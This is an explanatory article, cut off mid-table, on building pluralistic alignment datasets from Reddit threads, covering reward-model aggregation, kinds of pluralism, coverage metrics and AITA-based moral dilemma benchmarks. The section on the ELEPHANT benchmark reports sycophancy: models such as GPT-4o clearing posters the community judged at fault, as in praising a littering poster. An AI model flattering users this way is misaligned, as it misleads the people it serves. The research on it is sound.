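# Representing diverse moral and policy views in alignment datasets drawn from online discussions

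## What a discussion thread records and what it means to represent its views

Researchers in AI alignment collect posts, comments, votes and verdicts from sites such as Reddit to build datasets of how people disagree about moral and policy questions. They then compare the answers of large language models with these datasets, or use the datasets to change how the models answer. (A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt.) This work belongs to pluralistic alignment, the part of alignment research that aims to make models represent disagreement between people.

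### The anatomy of a thread

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" as an illustration. Suppose a resident asks this in the local community on Reddit, a discussion site whose users run their own communities, called subreddits. The resident writes a post with a title and some text. Other users comment on the post or reply to comments, and readers vote the post and each comment up or down. The post, with its comments and votes, is a discussion thread.

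A researcher receives a discussion thread as a table of records. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes an archive of about 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to 2019. Each comment's record includes its text, the author's account name, the time, and an identifier for whatever it replies to. That identifier lets a researcher rebuild the conversation and separate direct answers to the resident's question from an argument three replies down. Other fields show whether the author edited the comment later (perhaps after most of the votes came in) and when the archive copied it.

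Each comment also has a score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so a comment with 300 upvotes and 290 downvotes scores the same as one with ten upvotes and no downvotes. This is a drawback for a dataset about disagreement, though a separate field flags some comments as controversial. Reddit also deliberately blurs the score to hinder spam bots. The main fields don't record a commenter's age, sex or country, unless the commenter chooses to include them in the short tag beside their username.

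Rules also shape the thread. According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), a filing to the state of California, employees enforce a sitewide content policy, partly with automated tools, while volunteer moderators write and enforce each community's rules and do most of the day-to-day removal. When a comment is removed, the archive shows a "removed" marker where the text was, according to *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), a study of how Reddit communities regulate themselves. A researcher can therefore count the removals without learning what the commenters wrote. Removed posts can be harder to recover. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset about moderation, leaves them out because they are not accessible.

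Threads on moral questions have the same parts and often a verdict label too. On the subreddit r/AmITheAsshole, users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example title "AITA for not paying for my brother's graduate school?" Commenters reply with a label, which is a short code for who was in the wrong, and a reason. The label makes the views in these threads much easier to count than those in the thread about streets, where someone first has to work out what view each comment expresses.

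### Why alignment researchers want this record

The usual way of aligning a model starts from a different kind of data. Human annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a function that gives any answer a single numerical score, to predict those picks, and adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. In the standard version the reward model assumes that

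$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where the left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, and $r$ is the score. There is one $r$ for everybody. If annotators disagree because they want different things, the formula has nowhere to put that fact, and the fitting procedure treats the conflict as noise around a shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that many developers go further and reduce each comparison to its majority vote before they fit anything.

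According to their survey, when people disagree, the fitted reward model ranks answers exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would. This holds under idealised conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

The car-free streets question shows the effect. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical figures, 50% of people want to expand car-free streets broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. Assume also that the first and last groups rank exemptions second, and that the exemptions group splits evenly on its second choice. Broad expansion then wins 50% of its comparisons with the exemptions answer and 65% of those with current access, an average of 0.575. The exemptions answer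 wins 50% of its comparisons with broad expansion and 80% of those with current access, an average of 0.65. It gets the highest reward although only 30% of people put it first, and the more strongly later training optimizes for reward, the more often the model will give that answer.

If a system has to act on a single answer, a compromise that few people strongly object to may be a sensible choice. But it is a poor answer for a user who asks what people think about car-free streets. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda is criticised for favouring bland answers over distinctive ones with both strong support and strong opposition.

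A thread records disagreement in the participants' own words. This matters because annotators who compare two answers can only choose between views already presented to them, a limit that Wu and Bodhwani stress. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), by Mundada, Surana and colleagues, uses about 1,200 Reddit threads. They gave their peer reviewers a more practical reason for using Reddit, which is that it offers natural discussion with votes, on a scale that other researchers can collect again. The drawback is that nobody selected the commenters to represent any population.

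### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "representing" the views in a thread, and later work has largely kept its terms.

Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question $x$, the window $W(x)$ is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its output contains that whole set and nothing else, $M(x) = W(x)$. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it, though the second criterion is very open to dispute. In one reply about car-free streets, such a model would present the cases for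 broad expansion, for exemptions and for keeping current access. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such a reply could create false balance by presenting a weakly supported view as equal to a strong one, and they suggest stating how much support each view has.

Steerable pluralism means faithfully representing a given perspective, group or value on request. The model receives the question together with an attribute $a$, and its reply must be consistent with $a$. Wu and Bodhwani give the instruction to prioritize access for people with limited mobility. A good reply applies that priority throughout its argument. If the reply changes when the instruction changes, that is only weak evidence of faithful representation, since the model may be producing a stereotype of the group.

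Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a named population gives it:

$$P_M(y \mid x) \approx P_G(y \mid x)$$

Here $P_M$ is the model's probability of answer $y$ and $P_G$ is the share of population $G$ that gives it. If someone asks the model about car-free streets a thousand times, roughly 500 replies should favour broad expansion, 300 should favour exemptions and 200 should favour the status quo. The model should also give harmful opinions as often as the population does, which Sorensen and colleagues list as a limitation. They also point out that it is unclear who $G$ should be for a general-purpose chatbot.

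A model can easily meet one of these goals without meeting another. The model in the thousand-question test meets the distributional standard perfectly, yet each person who asks once hears only one view. A model that lays out all three views every time does well on Overton pluralism, but its replies contain no frequencies to compare.

Discussion data suit some of the three goals better than others. A test of Overton pluralism requires a list of views, which a thread supplies fairly directly. A distributional test requires each view's share in a population, and counts of comments or verdicts can supply this only if the researcher can say which population they represent. For steering, researchers sometimes ask the model to answer as members of the community would. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating a community as an ordinary demographic group, because its character may come from shared norms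 or from who chose to join.

### Whose views define success

Specifying the kind of pluralism settles what the model should do with disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani also ask whose preferences define success. They distinguish claims about a whole population, about countries or regions, and about subgroups such as an age band. The same survey can support all three kinds of claim, and a model can meet one standard while falling far short of another.

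The example uses two groups of equal size, labelled here as drivers and non-drivers, and a question with two options. Among drivers, 80% prefer option A, compared with 20% of non-drivers. The model reverses the two groups' preferences.

| Share choosing option A | Drivers | Non-drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

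Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. For drivers it is ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. For everyone together it is 0 because the two errors cancel. These numbers are hypothetical and show only that such cancellation is possible, but discussion data make it hard to rule out. Russo and colleagues, for instance, had explicit demographic information for only a limited subset of their commenters. Where the groups are unknown, a researcher can check only the right-hand column.

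The reference set is the collection of human views on a question that a researcher compares a model's answers against. The reference population is the people whose views the set is meant to represent. In the streets example, the reference set might be five views taken from a thread, and the reference population might be the subreddit's commenters, the city's residents or the country's adults. Claiming that the five views represent the country's adults is more ambitious than claiming that they represent the subreddit's commenters.

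Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works, up to October 14, 2026, and found that only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and an empirically grounded group of people. Four of those tested Overton pluralism, all against a population as a whole. They found no eligible study that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

### Coverage, validity and F1

For Overton pluralism the comparison between a model and a reference set comes down to counting. Write $O_H$ for the views in the reference set and $O_M$ for the views that the model offers. Then

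$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Coverage is the share of the reference set that the model's answer includes, and validity is the share of the model's views that match the reference set. Computer scientists know them as recall and precision. A common way to combine them is F1, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Coverage} \times \text{Validity}}{\text{Coverage} + \text{Validity}}$$

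Suppose the thread on car-free streets yields five views: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep current access, close streets only at weekends, and improve the buses first. A model generates the first three and a fourth, a toll on drivers, which nobody in the thread proposed. Three views match, so coverage is 3/5 = 0.60, validity is 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67.

Validity falls when a model pads its list. A model that lists ten views, including all five from the thread, has a coverage of 1.00 and a validity of 0.50. Its F1 is also 0.67, so it is better to report coverage and validity separately. Repetition can inflate validity. If the first model states its exemptions view twice in different words and nobody removes the duplicate, four of its five views seem to match and validity rises to 0.80. In open-ended text, a person or another model also has to decide when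 two differently worded passages express the same view, and the intersection in the formulas depends on that decision.

None of these scores depends on prevalence, or how common each view is. Suppose that 50%, 25%, 15%, 6% and 4% of commenters hold the five views. A model that includes the three most common views covers the opinions of 90% of commenters, while one that includes the three rarest covers those of 25%. If each model also includes one unmatched view, both score 0.60 for coverage, 0.75 for validity and 0.67 for F1.

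Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, report the same gap in survey data. They asked US participants about gun control and found six distinct viewpoints. A reply that reflected only two of them, one held by about 61% of participants and the other by about 5%, would have an unweighted coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, but a coverage of about 0.66 when weighted by prevalence. They publish both versions and argue that the weighted one is more practical when there are many rare opinions.

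A peer reviewer of the study by Mundada and colleagues objected to calling the unweighted score "Overton", because it mostly captured whether a view was present, while the Overton window takes prevalence into account. Mundada and colleagues replied that recent work on language models uses the term without weights, and that they had separately tested whether models can tell which opinions got more votes. The unweighted usage follows from the definition by Sorensen and colleagues, in which support helps decide whether a view gets into the window but has no further effect. A coverage score can therefore show which views a model omits, but checking whether the model has the balance of opinion right requires a different measurement.

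### From a population to a reference set

A series of choices reduces a population to a short list of views before these scores can be computed. The choices come in a fixed order, and each applies only to what remains after the previous one.

The researcher first chooses a platform. Choosing Reddit limits the record to its users, whatever population the study is meant to represent. The researcher then chooses a community. A city's general subreddit and a subreddit for cyclists would both discuss car-free streets, but with different participants and rules. Within that community, the researcher selects threads by date, topic or number of comments, and so accepts each question as a user worded it.

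Most readers of a thread can then choose whether to comment, and those who do have decided that they have something to add. Because of this self-selection, commenters may differ from everyone else.

Moderators remove some comments before a researcher collects the thread. The researcher may then drop comments that are too short, off topic or low in votes, or discard whole threads. This filtering can remove most of the data. Russo and colleagues began with 22,451 posts and ended with 1,618 dilemmas, mostly because they discarded posts that a model could still recognise as coming from r/AmITheAsshole.

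The last step is to group what remains into distinct views. Mundada and colleagues split comments into atomic opinions, statements that each express one view, and group the statements that mean the same thing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead group participants who agreed and disagreed with the same statements. Both methods require the researcher to decide how fine the groups should be, and that decision affects the scores. In the streets example, splitting "improve the buses first" into one view about fares and another about routes increases the reference set to six and lowers the model's coverage from 0.60 to 0.50, although the model's answer hasn't changed. Merging the buses view with the one about weekend closures instead raises coverage to 0.75.

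## Counting verdicts on everyday moral dilemmas

Commenters on r/AmITheAsshole, or AITA, choose from five verdict labels. NTA ("not the asshole") means the other party is in the wrong, and YTA ("you're the asshole") means the author of the post is. ESH ("everyone sucks here") blames both sides, NAH ("no assholes here") blames nobody, and INFO asks for more information. The labels are easy to count, but two people who both write NTA may have different reasons, which researchers have to measure separately.

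### The dilemmas people post

Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, collected AITA posts from June 2013 to April 2020 and kept the 108,307 that had a verdict, at least 50 words and at least ten comments. They ran a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on the posts up to the end of 2019 and got 70 clusters. Six of the researchers then named the clusters by hand, merged those with the same name and set aside three they couldn't agree on. This left 47 topics covering about 94% of the posts. The researchers also showed crowd workers new posts with four candidate topics each, and in 82% of answers the worker picked at least one of the algorithm's top two.

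Communication and relationships are the most common topics, and most posts combine at least two, such as family and money. Nguyen and colleagues found no topic for the kind of medical dilemmas seen in television dramas, probably because few people face them. Moderators ban posts about reproductive autonomy, revenge, violence and conflicts with large social groups, so these subjects are missing too. A dataset built from AITA is therefore good for studying disputes about weddings and roommates, but of little use for studying views on abortion.

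The community also gives each post an official verdict. After 18 hours, a bot tags the post with the label from its highest-scoring comment. In 2019, about 55% of posts received the NTA tag. Comment scores keep changing after the bot runs, so a researcher who collects the thread later can't be sure which comment decided the tag.

### From many verdicts to one

Two large datasets built partly from AITA appeared in 2020, and they treated the community's verdicts very differently.

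For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) took 30,000 AITA titles without their verdicts, removed the "AITA for", and added 74,000 one-sentence situations from a confessions subreddit, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Crowd workers read each situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb about it, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." They wrote 292,000 rules in total. Workers also labelled the rules, including by estimating how many people would agree with them.

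That estimate is the closest thing in the dataset to a measure of disagreement, but it is one worker's guess about other people's views. The workers also saw only titles, so they judged AITA situations such as "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend" without the details that commenters would have argued about. These limits were reasonable for Forbes and colleagues, who wanted to catalogue social norms in English-speaking North America, but they mean the dataset can't show how opinion on a particular dilemma divides.

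Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) kept the verdicts and the full text in *Scruples*, a corpus of 32,766 anecdotes from November 2018 to April 2019, with 626,714 judgments. They counted only comments that reply directly to the post, to make the judgments more independent. Because people sometimes edit their posts in response to criticism, the researchers recovered the original wording from a copy that a bot leaves in the comments. Each anecdote has a count for each of the five labels and a single leading label.

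Half the anecdotes have eight judgments or fewer, so another group of commenters could easily produce a different leading label. Even a predictor that knew the community's true share for each label would make mistakes. To estimate how well such a predictor would do, Lourie and colleagues assumed that each anecdote's true shares come from one common distribution, fitted that distribution to the observed counts, and calculated the predictor's average score. Its F1 on their test set, averaged over the five labels, was 0.71. Their best language model, from 2020, reached about 0.31, so noise in the labels explains only part of its shortfall from a perfect score.

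They also found that training on the full counts helps a little. When they replaced each anecdote's majority label with the shares of all five labels, their stronger model's cross-entropy, an error measure for predicted probabilities, fell from 1.043 to 1.027. This took almost no extra work because they had already collected the shares.

Many researchers nevertheless reduced each thread to one verdict. In *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021) collected 1.26 million labelled comments and described the top comment as the community's accepted judgment. A single verdict makes a thread in which 52% of commenters wrote NTA look the same as one in which 98% did. The top comment may also differ from the majority of comments, since many people who vote never comment. Single verdicts are convenient for training a system that has to give one answer, such as Delphi,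 a research prototype that makes moral judgments about one-line descriptions and was trained partly on AITA.

A later and more consequential use treats the single verdict as the right answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests for sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. One test uses 2,000 posts whose top comment says YTA and 2,000 whose top comment says NTA. In one post, the poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. A commenter replied that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o answered NTA and called the poster's intention "commendable". On average, the eight models tested cleared the poster in 42% of the YTA cases, ranging from 18% to 65% by model.

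This test is sensible for near-unanimous threads. But if 55% of commenters write YTA and 45% write NTA, a model that answers NTA agrees with almost half of them, and Cheng and colleagues still count its answer as sycophantic. The 42% therefore includes both flattery and ordinary disagreement, which can't be separated in a dataset with one label per post.

### How the Moral Dilemma Dataset works

Russo and colleagues kept the whole distribution of verdicts for this reason. They began with 22,451 AITA posts from July to December 2024 and 684,360 direct replies. They kept only the replies labelled NTA or YTA, which they recoded as "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

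Models may favor whoever tells the story, and because they are trained on a lot of Reddit text, their answers might reflect the familiar format rather than the dilemma. To reduce both effects, Russo and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each post without AITA's phrases and framing. They asked the same model three times whether the retelling still resembled AITA content, and discarded the dilemma if any answer was yes. Only 7.2% of the dilemmas remained. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

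Each dilemma has a consensus level, the share of verdicts on the majority side, which runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity. To test a model, they gave it the retelling as many times as there were human judgments and asked for a verdict followed by a short reason. The gap for dilemma $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \left|P_i^{\text{human}}(\text{acceptable}) - P_i^{\text{model}}(\text{acceptable})\right|$$

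With only two possible verdicts, the total variation distance between the commenters' verdicts and the model's is the absolute difference in how often each finds the behaviour acceptable. If 60% of commenters find it acceptable and the model answers "acceptable" 90% of the time, the distance is 0.30.

They tested ten models. OpenAI's came closest to the commenters, with average gaps of 0.23 for o1, 0.24 for o3-mini and 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 0.29, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had 0.33. The others were Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B (0.31 each), Mistral Large (0.32) and DBRX Instruct (0.34). Drawing answers from all ten models together gave the smallest gap, 0.22. Instructions to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender gave 0.29, a larger gap than the OpenAI models had without such instructions.

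These results use temperature 1, which leaves some randomness in the model's choice of words. At temperature 0, which removes nearly all of that randomness, every gap was larger, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.29 to 0.41. A model's measured "opinion" therefore depends partly on temperature, a setting most users never see.

The gap was small where commenters agreed and grew as they disagreed more. In dilemmas with a consensus level near 0.5, it was about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the ten models together. Even the best models often gave one dominant verdict on these dilemmas.

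All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the numbers describe an older generation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested some slightly newer ones (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) on 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025. It measured how stable the models' verdicts are, not how far they are from the commenters' verdicts. Stability is still relevant because a model that nearly always repeats its verdict can't reproduce an even split among commenters. At a temperature of 0.4, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of posts, and DeepSeek V3, the least consistent model, did so on 87%.

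### How much of the gap is noise

Each gap compares two small samples, about 32 commenters and 32 model answers. Suppose that the people who might comment are evenly split, and that the model also answers "acceptable" with a probability of exactly one half. The true gap is zero, but the two samples will rarely match. The difference between their shares has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{32} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{32}} = 0.125$$

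and the average absolute difference is about $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times that, or 0.10. A perfect model would therefore still show an average gap of about 0.10 on evenly split dilemmas. At a consensus level of 0.95 the same calculation gives about 0.04.

So a small part of the increase in the gap as consensus falls would appear even if nothing were wrong with the models. The reported gaps of 0.30 to 0.34 are at least three times the floor, and when the true gap is that large, noise lowers the measured value about as often as it raises it. The floor could be somewhat higher than 0.10, because AITA commenters can read one another's verdicts before writing their own, and 32 verdicts that influence each other provide less information than 32 independent ones.

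An average gap of 0.25 is easier to interpret alongside the scores two simple strategies would get. The first column of scores is for a model that splits its answers evenly on every dilemma without reading it, and the second is for a model that always gives the majority's verdict. Both columns ignore sampling noise, and all the figures use the midpoint of each consensus range.

| Consensus level | Even split every time | Majority verdict every time | Perfect model, noise only |
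|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Both strategies average 0.25, the same as GPT-4o-mini and better than seven of the ten models. The tie doesn't depend much on the midpoints. On a dilemma with consensus level $c$, the even split scores $c - 0.5$ and the majority verdict scores $1 - c$. These scores always add up to 0.5, so at least one of the two strategies must average 0.25 or less on any set of dilemmas. An overall average near 0.25 is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model reflects moral disagreement, and the breakdown by consensus level is much more useful.

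In the breakdown, the models are closer to the majority strategy. Their gap of 0.34 on the most divided dilemmas is well above the 0.05 that an even split would give, but below the 0.45 for a model that never varies its answer. Any model that gives firm verdicts and usually agrees with the majority would show the same slope. The finding by Russo and colleagues that models fail where people disagree is therefore real, but it mostly reflects models answering the same way each time. Such consistency fails the distributional standard, though it needn't count against a model built for another kind of pluralism.

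It is also somewhat unclear which dilemmas are in which row. Russo and colleagues describe the consensus ranges as having a fixed width, but the five groups contain 324, 324, 324, 323 and 323 dilemmas. Fixed-width ranges would be very unlikely to produce such even groups, whereas sorting the dilemmas by consensus and cutting the list into fifths would produce exactly these sizes. If they did this, the "0.5–0.6" group may include dilemmas with much more consensus than its name suggests. Small samples can also put dilemmas in the wrong group. If people were evenly split on a dilemma, a sample of 32 verdicts would still show a consensus level above 0.6 about one time in five.

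### Comparing the reasons

To compare reasons, Russo and colleagues used Value Kaleidoscope, a language model from 2024 that extracts moral values, rights and duties from text. They adapted it to extract only values and ran it on every explanation written by humans and models. It returned 3,783 different expressions, many very specific, such as "emotional well-being of your brother".

They reduced these in three steps. First, they converted each expression into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped expressions with similar numbers into 73 clusters. GPT-4o-mini then named the clusters and moved expressions that seemed misplaced. Finally, five human annotators merged, corrected and removed clusters, and four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

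Commenters and models share nine of their ten most frequent values, including autonomy, care and respect, but models rely on them more heavily. The top ten values account for 81.6% of models' mentions and 35.2% of commenters'. Autonomy alone makes up 22.3% of models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of commenters'. Russo and colleagues call the combined difference in verdicts and values the "pluralistic moral gap". They used the human value counts to build Dynamic Moral Profiling, a prompting method meant to narrow the gap.

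The difference looks smaller within single dilemmas. Normalised entropy, which is 0 if every mention is of the same value and 1 if all values are equally common, averaged 0.57 per dilemma for people and 0.46 for models. If the scale covers all 60 values, these averages correspond to about ten equally common values per dilemma for people and seven for models. Much of the contrast in the top-ten figures must then come from models reusing the same few values across dilemmas, while people change theirs to suit the case.

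I would expect some difference of this kind to survive any reasonable method, but its size is uncertain.

The 73 clusters overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.09, where 1 means clean separation and 0 means that neighbouring clusters run together. The published list of 60 values has only 59 entries, and it lacks four of the ten values (protection, prosperity, emotionality and self-care) that Russo and colleagues name as most underused by models. The study also compares about 32 different commenters with repeated answers from a model. A single commenter who explained 1,618 verdicts might well rely on a short list of favourite values too. Commenters also use slang and sarcasm, which an automatic extractor may sort into more categories than the writers had in mind.

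### What the filtering and rewriting change

Russo and colleagues justify dropping ESH, NAH and INFO by reporting that NTA and YTA account for 98.6% of all comments. Earlier studies found larger shares for the dropped labels. In a sample of the *Scruples* data, Lourie and colleagues found that the three made up 15.8% of judgments. Botzer and colleagues, who had already removed INFO, found that ESH and NAH made up about 14%. Habits on the subreddit may have changed by 2024, but the newer figures are hard to check. The published paper gives the final shares as 63% YTA and 27% NTA, which add up to only 90% in a dataset that should contain just those two labels. The preprint gives the same two percentages the other way round, so neither pair is safe to use.

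The choice matters most for the divided dilemmas that the dataset is supposed to capture. A hypothetical thread might have 45 NTA verdicts, 15 YTA and 40 ESH. If a researcher drops ESH, 75% of the remaining verdicts are in the author's favour. But an ESH verdict means that both the author and the other party are at fault, and Nguyen and colleagues and Botzer and colleagues both group it with YTA when they need two categories. Only 45% of the verdicts are then in the author's favour, so the majority is against the author.

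The filter removes 93% of the dilemmas and keeps only those that GPT-4o-mini didn't recognise as AITA material, so it selects for dilemmas that are unusual for the subreddit. Russo and colleagues don't compare the topics or consensus levels of the kept dilemmas with those of the other 20,833. The filter's benefit is also uncertain because, according to their preprint, the posts date from after the GPT models' training data ended, so those models are unlikely to have memorised the threads. The filter mostly removes dilemmas in a recognisable genre, which is the genre the human verdicts came from.

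The rewriting may matter even more, because the commenters judged the original posts and the models judged the retellings. To check that the retellings kept the meaning, Russo and colleagues showed 100 people either originals or retellings and asked who the narrator was, what the issue was, how many parties there were and which action was in dispute. The two groups' answers agreed 86% to 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the retellings kept the basic facts, but Russo and colleagues did not ask these participants for a verdict.

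van Nuenen and Sachdeva show why a verdict could change even if the facts don't. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, make controlled edits to their AITA posts and compared the verdicts before and after. Small surface edits, such as an added remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. This is within the 4% to 13% that the models showed when they simply judged the same post again. Changes in point of view flipped 24.3%, and retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3%. The five sample retellings that Russo and colleagues publish are all in the third person.

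A dataset with two verdicts would register only the flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame, which made up 58% of flips across all the edits to the posts. If the same share holds for third-person retellings, about 16% of their verdicts would switch sides, some of them through ordinary randomness. That is substantial next to average gaps of 0.22 to 0.34. The flips were also concentrated in ambiguous cases. Across all the edits, verdicts that blamed nobody flipped 54% of the time, compared with 9% for those that blamed the other party.

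Russo and colleagues also have evidence that rewriting posts changes models' verdicts, though they present it as a success. They compared models' verdicts with commenters' using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. On original posts, the divergence was 0.12 where over 90% of commenters supported the author and above 0.35 where over 90% condemned the author. After rewriting, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. The larger gap on original posts that condemned the author supports the finding by Cheng and colleagues that models are too lenient towards the person asking, since it appears even in threads with almost no disagreement. The drop after rewriting also means that the dataset understates the gap real users would encounter, because they tell their own stories in the first person.

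Some retellings also don't make clear whose behaviour is being judged. One describes a 16-year-old cashier whose sister, a supervisor at the same restaurant, files a disciplinary report against her. The prompt asks whether "the main actor's behavior" is acceptable, but the retelling doesn't say which sister wrote the post. A model could give a reasonable verdict on the wrong sister, and the score would count it as a moral disagreement with the commenters.

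The form of the question also affects the verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. When they gave the models the dilemma without asking for a judgment, the share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many replies gave no verdict. Russo and colleagues always asked for the verdict first and allowed only two answers, so the gaps they found apply to models given that instruction.

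The fragility study tested only models, but human readers might also judge a story differently when a stranger tells it in the third person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even a careful rewrite can alter how responsible someone appears. Collecting new human verdicts on a few hundred of the retellings would settle much of this. If they matched the verdicts in the original comments, the rewriting would be harmless, and if they didn't, researchers could compare the models with people who had read the same text.

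## Extracting distinct opinions from comment threads

Most discussion threads have no verdict labels, so a researcher has to decide what to record about each comment. Trained readers can mark which moral concerns a comment raises, using the same short list for every thread. Opinions are harder to record because each question needs its own list.

### Labelling moral concerns by hand

Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, used a fixed list to label 16,123 English comments from 11 subreddits (they count 12 because r/Conservative appears in two of their three groups). They looked for active communities where they expected a wide range of moral concerns, and they wanted some political discussion from outside the US. The US politics group contains r/politics, r/Conservative for the language of the right and r/antiwork for the language of the left. The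 everyday group contains AITA and communities for confessions, relationship advice and nostalgia. The last group covers French politics in the first half of 2017, when France elected a president, and draws on r/europe, r/worldnews and three other communities. Because every comment is in English, that group will miss most arguments between French voters.

For the US and everyday groups, the researchers kept only comments with a Reddit score of at least 10, which removes opinions that the community disliked or never noticed. They also found that a random sample would contain too little moral language to train a classifier. They therefore used a program to rate how close each comment's words were in meaning to seed words for each moral concern, and drew half of the comments from the top 5% of these ratings. For a single concern, this makes a comment above the cutoff 19 times as likely to enter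 the sample as one below it. The resulting corpus is better for training, but it can't be used to estimate how often Reddit users moralise.

The labels come from a version of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory, that sorts moral concerns into six kinds: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity. Annotators could also mark "thin morality", a moral judgment that doesn't clearly appeal to any of the six. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then chose five to finish the work, partly because those five agreed well with the others. They had told the annotators not to abandon their own beliefs just to agree more often, but choosing people for their agreement works against that instruction. The annotators leaned liberal and came from wealthier households than the average American.

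At least three annotators read each comment, and the published counts include a label if at least half of them chose it, so a two-two split among four annotators counts as a yes. The individual labels are more informative about disagreement than these totals, but the disagreement is among annotators over what a comment means.

The main limitation for measuring pluralism is that a label records the kind of concern but not the position. In a thread about car-free streets, one commenter might want to protect children from traffic, and another might worry about a disabled parent who can't walk from the bus stop. An annotator could reasonably label both comments "care", although one supports the policy and the other opposes it. To check whether a model covers both arguments, a researcher needs the arguments themselves.

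### Choosing communities and threads for WildSCOPE

Mundada and colleagues extract arguments from the comments in WildSCOPE, their dataset of about 1,200 threads from AITA, r/AskPolitics and r/AskEconomics. Their method, PluralEval, turns each thread into a reference set and scores a model's answer against it. They developed the dataset and method because most existing tests of pluralism use multiple-choice or other closed questions, while people usually ask chatbots for free-text answers.

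The three communities cover moral dilemmas, politics and economics, all subjects that people argue about at length. Their format also suits the method because posts ask questions and direct replies usually answer them. In a community for news links, many comments would respond to a headline or to each other, so it would be less clear what question their opinions answered.

Economics is a slightly awkward fit for PluralEval, which compares claims with each other but not with evidence. Whether a city should cap rents depends partly on values, but whether rent caps reduce construction is an empirical question, and a popular but false answer to it can enter the reference set as one more viewpoint.

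In their coverage experiment, which tests whether a model suppresses views that conflict with the user's, Mundada and colleagues kept only threads with enough contradictory viewpoints, since there would otherwise be little to suppress. A peer reviewer called this "a fairly major filter" and wanted the paper to mention it earlier. The researchers replied that it applies only to this experiment, not to their two tests of popularity. The filter is reasonable for its purpose, but the coverage results may not hold for questions on which commenters mostly agree.

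### From comments to viewpoints

An invented r/AskPolitics thread, "Should voting be compulsory?", shows how the method works. It has six comments.

| Comment | Score | Atomic opinions |
|---|---|---|
| A. Yes, then parties can't win just by exciting their own fans. Keep the fine small, though. | 120 | Parties would have to appeal to more people. Any fine should be small. |
| B. No. A right to vote includes a right to stay at home. | 45 | People have a right not to vote. |
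| C. Politicians would finally have to talk to everyone. | 30 | Parties would have to appeal to more people. |
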